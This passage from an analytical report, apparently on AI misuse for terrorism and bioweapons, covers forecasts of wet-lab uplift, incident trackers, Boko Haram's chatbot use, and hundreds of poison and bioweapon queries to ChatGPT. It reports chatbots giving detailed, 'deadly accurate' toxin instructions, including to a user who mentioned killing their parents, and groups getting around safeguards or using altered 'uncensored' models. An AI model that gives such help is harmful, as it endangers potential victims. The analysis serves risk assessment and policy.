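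The trial is therefore a rough guide to what novices could have done with the largest open-weight models of early 2026. It may also apply to the best models for a home computer. If those models still match the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier, they had reached o3's general level by about April 2026, at least on benchmarks. No laboratory trial has tested a model running on a gaming graphics card.

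### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict, before the results were known, how many participants would complete the core tasks. The forecasters were 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
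|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Most forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do and how much models would help them. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual completion rates, but implied a smaller relative gain from models than the superforecasters' did. The virologists may have overestimated novices' abilities more than AI's. The groups were small and their differences were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that superforecasters predict such trials better than specialists.

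Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the results. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

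The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with 2026 models. If 25% of people with models succeeded, against 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%. If the success rate reached 50%, it was 1.3%. A simple formula roughly reproduces these answers:

risk = 0.2% + 0.1% × (success rate with models / 5%)

The formula gives 0.3% for a success rate of 5%, 0.7% for 25% and 1.2% for 50%. The forecasters did not use it, but judging by their answers, they seem to have believed that about a third of the original risk depended on what novices could do in a laboratory, and the rest on other sources, such as accidents and trained attackers. That would explain why a fivefold increase in novices' success only roughly doubled the estimated risk.

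These estimates are opinions that no trial can check directly. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed after the forecasters saw the results and one another's predictions, but closer agreement does not show that their estimates became more accurate.

After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. If the internet-only rate stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need about 650 people per group to detect a rise to 11% among people with models. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

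## Records of real misuse

The people in the laboratory trials did not want to hurt anyone. Researchers can't recruit people who do, and such people may be more persistent or less careful than volunteers. The only direct evidence about them is records of real plots and attacks, which come from police, courts, journalists and the companies that run chatbots. These records have no control group. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, argues that Western governments and companies have little or no integrated assessment of the threat from terrorists using the leading models.

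### Counting the cases

Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation behind the counter-terrorism benchmark, also keeps a tracker of real incidents. German broadcaster DW describes the organisation as an online watchdog supported by the United Nations counter-terrorism directorate. By July 2026, the tracker held more than 30 public cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026).

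A case qualifies only if AI acted as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. This covers more than terrorism, since a school attack with no political motive could count as mass violence. The announcement doesn't say how much an AI tool must have contributed, or whether any of the cases involved a local model.

The 70 deaths are deaths in attacks where somebody used AI, which is different from deaths that AI caused. In principle, the second number is:

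additional deaths = Σ dᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the number of deaths in case i, and qᵢ is the number expected without the AI tool, divided by dᵢ. If q were 0.95 in every case, three or four of the 70 deaths would be additional. If it were 0.5, 35 would be. q could exceed 1 if bad advice made an attack less deadly. Nobody can observe q directly, so the count shows that people who mean harm use these tools, but it doesn't measure how much the tools help them.

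### Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence concerns Boko Haram, an Islamist armed group in Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, they described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, build more powerful explosives, maintain weapons and keep their operations secret.

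Unlike a lone user with a chatbot, the group had an organised programme and plenty of other help. Its two factions set up AI units that included engineers and weapons specialists, according to *এআই দিয়ে কীভাবে বোমা তৈরি, হামলার পরিকল্পনা ও যুদ্ধকৌশল ঠিক করছে আইএস*, an article about the study in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. Trainers from the wider Islamic State movement supplied laptops, chatbot accounts and paid subscriptions. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, adds that the laptops came with encryption software.

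In one case, a faction wanted its fighters to cross trenches by copying a motorcycle jump from a film, and asked AI how to do it. The Decoder reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) cites a New York Times account that the faction used the technique in a successful attack. Pearl suggests that a good book on motocross would probably have helped too. The chatbot may have contributed to the outcome, but the outcome clearly depended on practice and on commanders who accepted heavy losses.

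A former commander told Juelich that AI answered every question the group had. But members may have misjudged how much the answers helped, as one team in the RAND trial apparently did.

tportal's *Alati koje koristite svaki dan postali su oružje*, a Croatian report based on the New York Times, gives replies from Google and Meta, which have their own reasons to play the findings down. Google reviewed the study and concluded that Gemini's answers were not specific enough to enable real misuse. Meta said that the research mostly concerned older versions of its models. Meta's point about the date is reasonable, since Prothom Alo reports that the study covers AI use only in 2023 and 2024. But the study is therefore a poor guide to what the group could get from current models, which are much more capable.

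The former members also said the group had previously considered weapons that could cause mass casualties. Juelich found that the group's use of AI remained conventional, but she treats their enthusiasm as a warning about chemical and biological weapons.

### Individual attackers

There is less evidence about people acting alone. GNET describes the June 2025 arrest of someone in New York for throwing a home-made explosive device onto subway tracks. The suspect claimed to have "used AI" to help make it. If that is true, it is the kind of misuse that tests of local models try to anticipate. But the claim doesn't establish which model the suspect used, whether its advice was correct or what else the suspect had read.

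A 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, used generative AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for a school stabbing in May 2025. A stabbing requires little technical knowledge, so any contribution from AI was probably more planning or encouragement than instructions. GNET also lists a January 2025 explosion in Las Vegas, in which a person who had used AI to help plan it died by suicide. It concludes that AI's specific impact is difficult to determine in all three cases.

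A case in India is closer to the biological weapons that worry governments. According to the business magazine Inc., Indian authorities arrested a doctor in 2025 who was plotting to attack crowded areas with a plant toxin. Inc. cites an Indian Express report that officials had recovered evidence from the doctor's ChatGPT history. A doctor has scientific training and can find medical literature, so the chatbot was unlikely to be the only source available. The arrest also came before any attack, so there is no outcome to attribute to the model.

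### Hundreds of questions to ChatGPT

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Pearl says the report strongly implies that these were ordinary users rather than people hired to test the system. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons.

The Romanian article *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* says that people put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok. It adds that the Journal could not tell whether the conversations were real attempts to get weapons information or tests of the systems' limits. At least one exchange was hard to dismiss as curiosity, because the user asked how to prepare a deadly toxin, received a detailed explanation and then mentioned wanting to kill their parents.

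The accounts give different dates for the conversations. Pearl places them in the summer of 2025, and the Romanian article places them in early 2026. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says they have taken place since the summer of 2025, which could cover both dates.

Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate", according to the Journal's unnamed sources. Employees said that even high school biology students could follow some of the instructions. These judgments are better evidence than a compliance rate, but the specialists saw only conversations that someone had already picked out as worrying. The published accounts don't include the share of answers that were accurate, and they include no report that any of these users tried to make anything.

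The Decoder also reports that OpenAI classed GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. The surveys describe the same trade-off between harmful compliance and excessive refusal, but this case involved real users.

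### What a provider can see

The Journal could report these conversations only because OpenAI had records of them. A provider can store conversations, search them for warning signs, close accounts and call the police. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. American federal law does not require it to. OpenAI told the newspaper that it refers a case to the authorities when it judges the danger credible and real.

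A provider can get that judgement wrong. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a shooter who allegedly planned an attack with ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the local police, but the company did not do so.

With a local model, no company could give such a warning. The developer doesn't know who is running the model or what they ask, and a site that offers it for download can count downloads but can't see conversations. NPR therefore had to rely on anecdotes when it looked into altered models. One came from the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, which found a message from a member of a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a New York landmark. The claim may have been a boast, and the model may not have run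 locally, since websites can also run altered models for their users.

Misuse of a local model can still come to light if the user confesses, brags or leaves traces on a computer that police seize. But such evidence usually emerges only if the user has attracted attention in some other way. Misuse goes unrecorded if the user is never caught or nobody examines their computer for a model.

Invented numbers show how little an absence of known cases proves. Suppose 20 plots involved a local model, and each had a 5% chance of becoming publicly known as such a case. The chance that none would be known is:

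0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that there were 20 plots using a local model or none, and that each plot had about a 5% chance of becoming known. If no cases are known, the probability that there were 20 falls modestly, from 50% to about 26%. If each plot instead had a 50% chance of becoming known, as might be true of a closely monitored hosted service, the chance that all 20 stayed hidden would be about one in a million, and the absence of known cases would be close to proof that there were no plots. A lack of known cases can therefore be much less reassuring for a local model than for a hosted one.

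### What a chat log can prove

The records can also make AI look more important than it was. After an arrest, investigators examine the suspect's phone and computer, and a chatbot conversation about weapons makes a striking headline. The conversation proves that the suspect used a chatbot, but they may not have needed it.

As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more attackers will use them too. Suppose there are 200 plots a year and chatbots make no difference to any of them. If the share of plotters who ask a chatbot about their plans rises from 10% to 50%, the number of plots with an incriminating chat log rises from 20 to 100. A tracker would show a fivefold increase in AI-assisted plots even though the plotters were no more dangerous than before.

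Investigators could get stronger evidence of dependence by comparing chat logs with search histories, purchases and earlier attempts to establish the order of events. The model probably mattered if a suspect tried something and failed, searched for the reason without success, received a correct explanation from the model and then succeeded, but probably not if the chat log only repeats what the suspect had already bookmarked. None of the accounts of individual attackers above includes such a comparison.

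Logs may also contain help that has little to do with technical instructions. Pearl finds that most of the help chatbots have allegedly given attackers so far has been general advice and encouragement. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at an American counter-terrorism centre, told NPR that he worries more about altered models encouraging users than about the information they provide, especially when a user has no other social contact. A test that scores only the technical content of answers would miss this encouragement.

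### What terrorists adopt

Some terrorism scholars think warnings about AI overlook how terrorists choose their methods. Terrorists tend to prefer weapons that are cheap, reliable and easy to get, such as knives and vehicles. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious operational capability. In these scholars' view, chatbots make propaganda and research more efficient but don't give terrorists important new abilities.

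Recent European figures are consistent with this. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that European Union countries recorded 45 completed, failed or foiled terrorist attacks in 2025, compared with 58 in 2024. Most of the attacks and plots in 2025 involved people using simple methods, alone or in small cells. The fall is weak evidence about AI, because chance could easily produce a difference of 13 between totals this small, and terrorism arrests rose from 449 to 486 over the same period.

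The counterargument is that an altered model on a private computer is also cheap, simple and easy to get, so if terrorists prefer convenient tools, they should like local models. This argument is strongest for small models, because the largest open-weight models still need data-centre hardware.

Both sides can be right, because a convenient source of advice doesn't make a biological weapon easy to build. The sceptics' argument is stronger against fears of unusual weapons than against the idea that terrorists will use local models at all. The Council of Europe says that many attacks in Europe use low-tech methods, even though technology plays a key role in preparing them. The experts cited by tportal likewise doubt that AI can replace the experience, organisation and logistics that complex attacks require, but think it could make less experienced people more capable. Boko Haram's case is consistent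 with this, since the group adopted chatbots eagerly and used them for conventional fighting.

The group paid for hosted chatbots and learned to get around their safeguards, although altered open-weight models were already available. The hosted models were probably more capable, and they didn't require an expensive graphics card. If providers get better at shutting out such users, local models will become more attractive. The number of recorded cases could then fall while actual misuse stayed the same.
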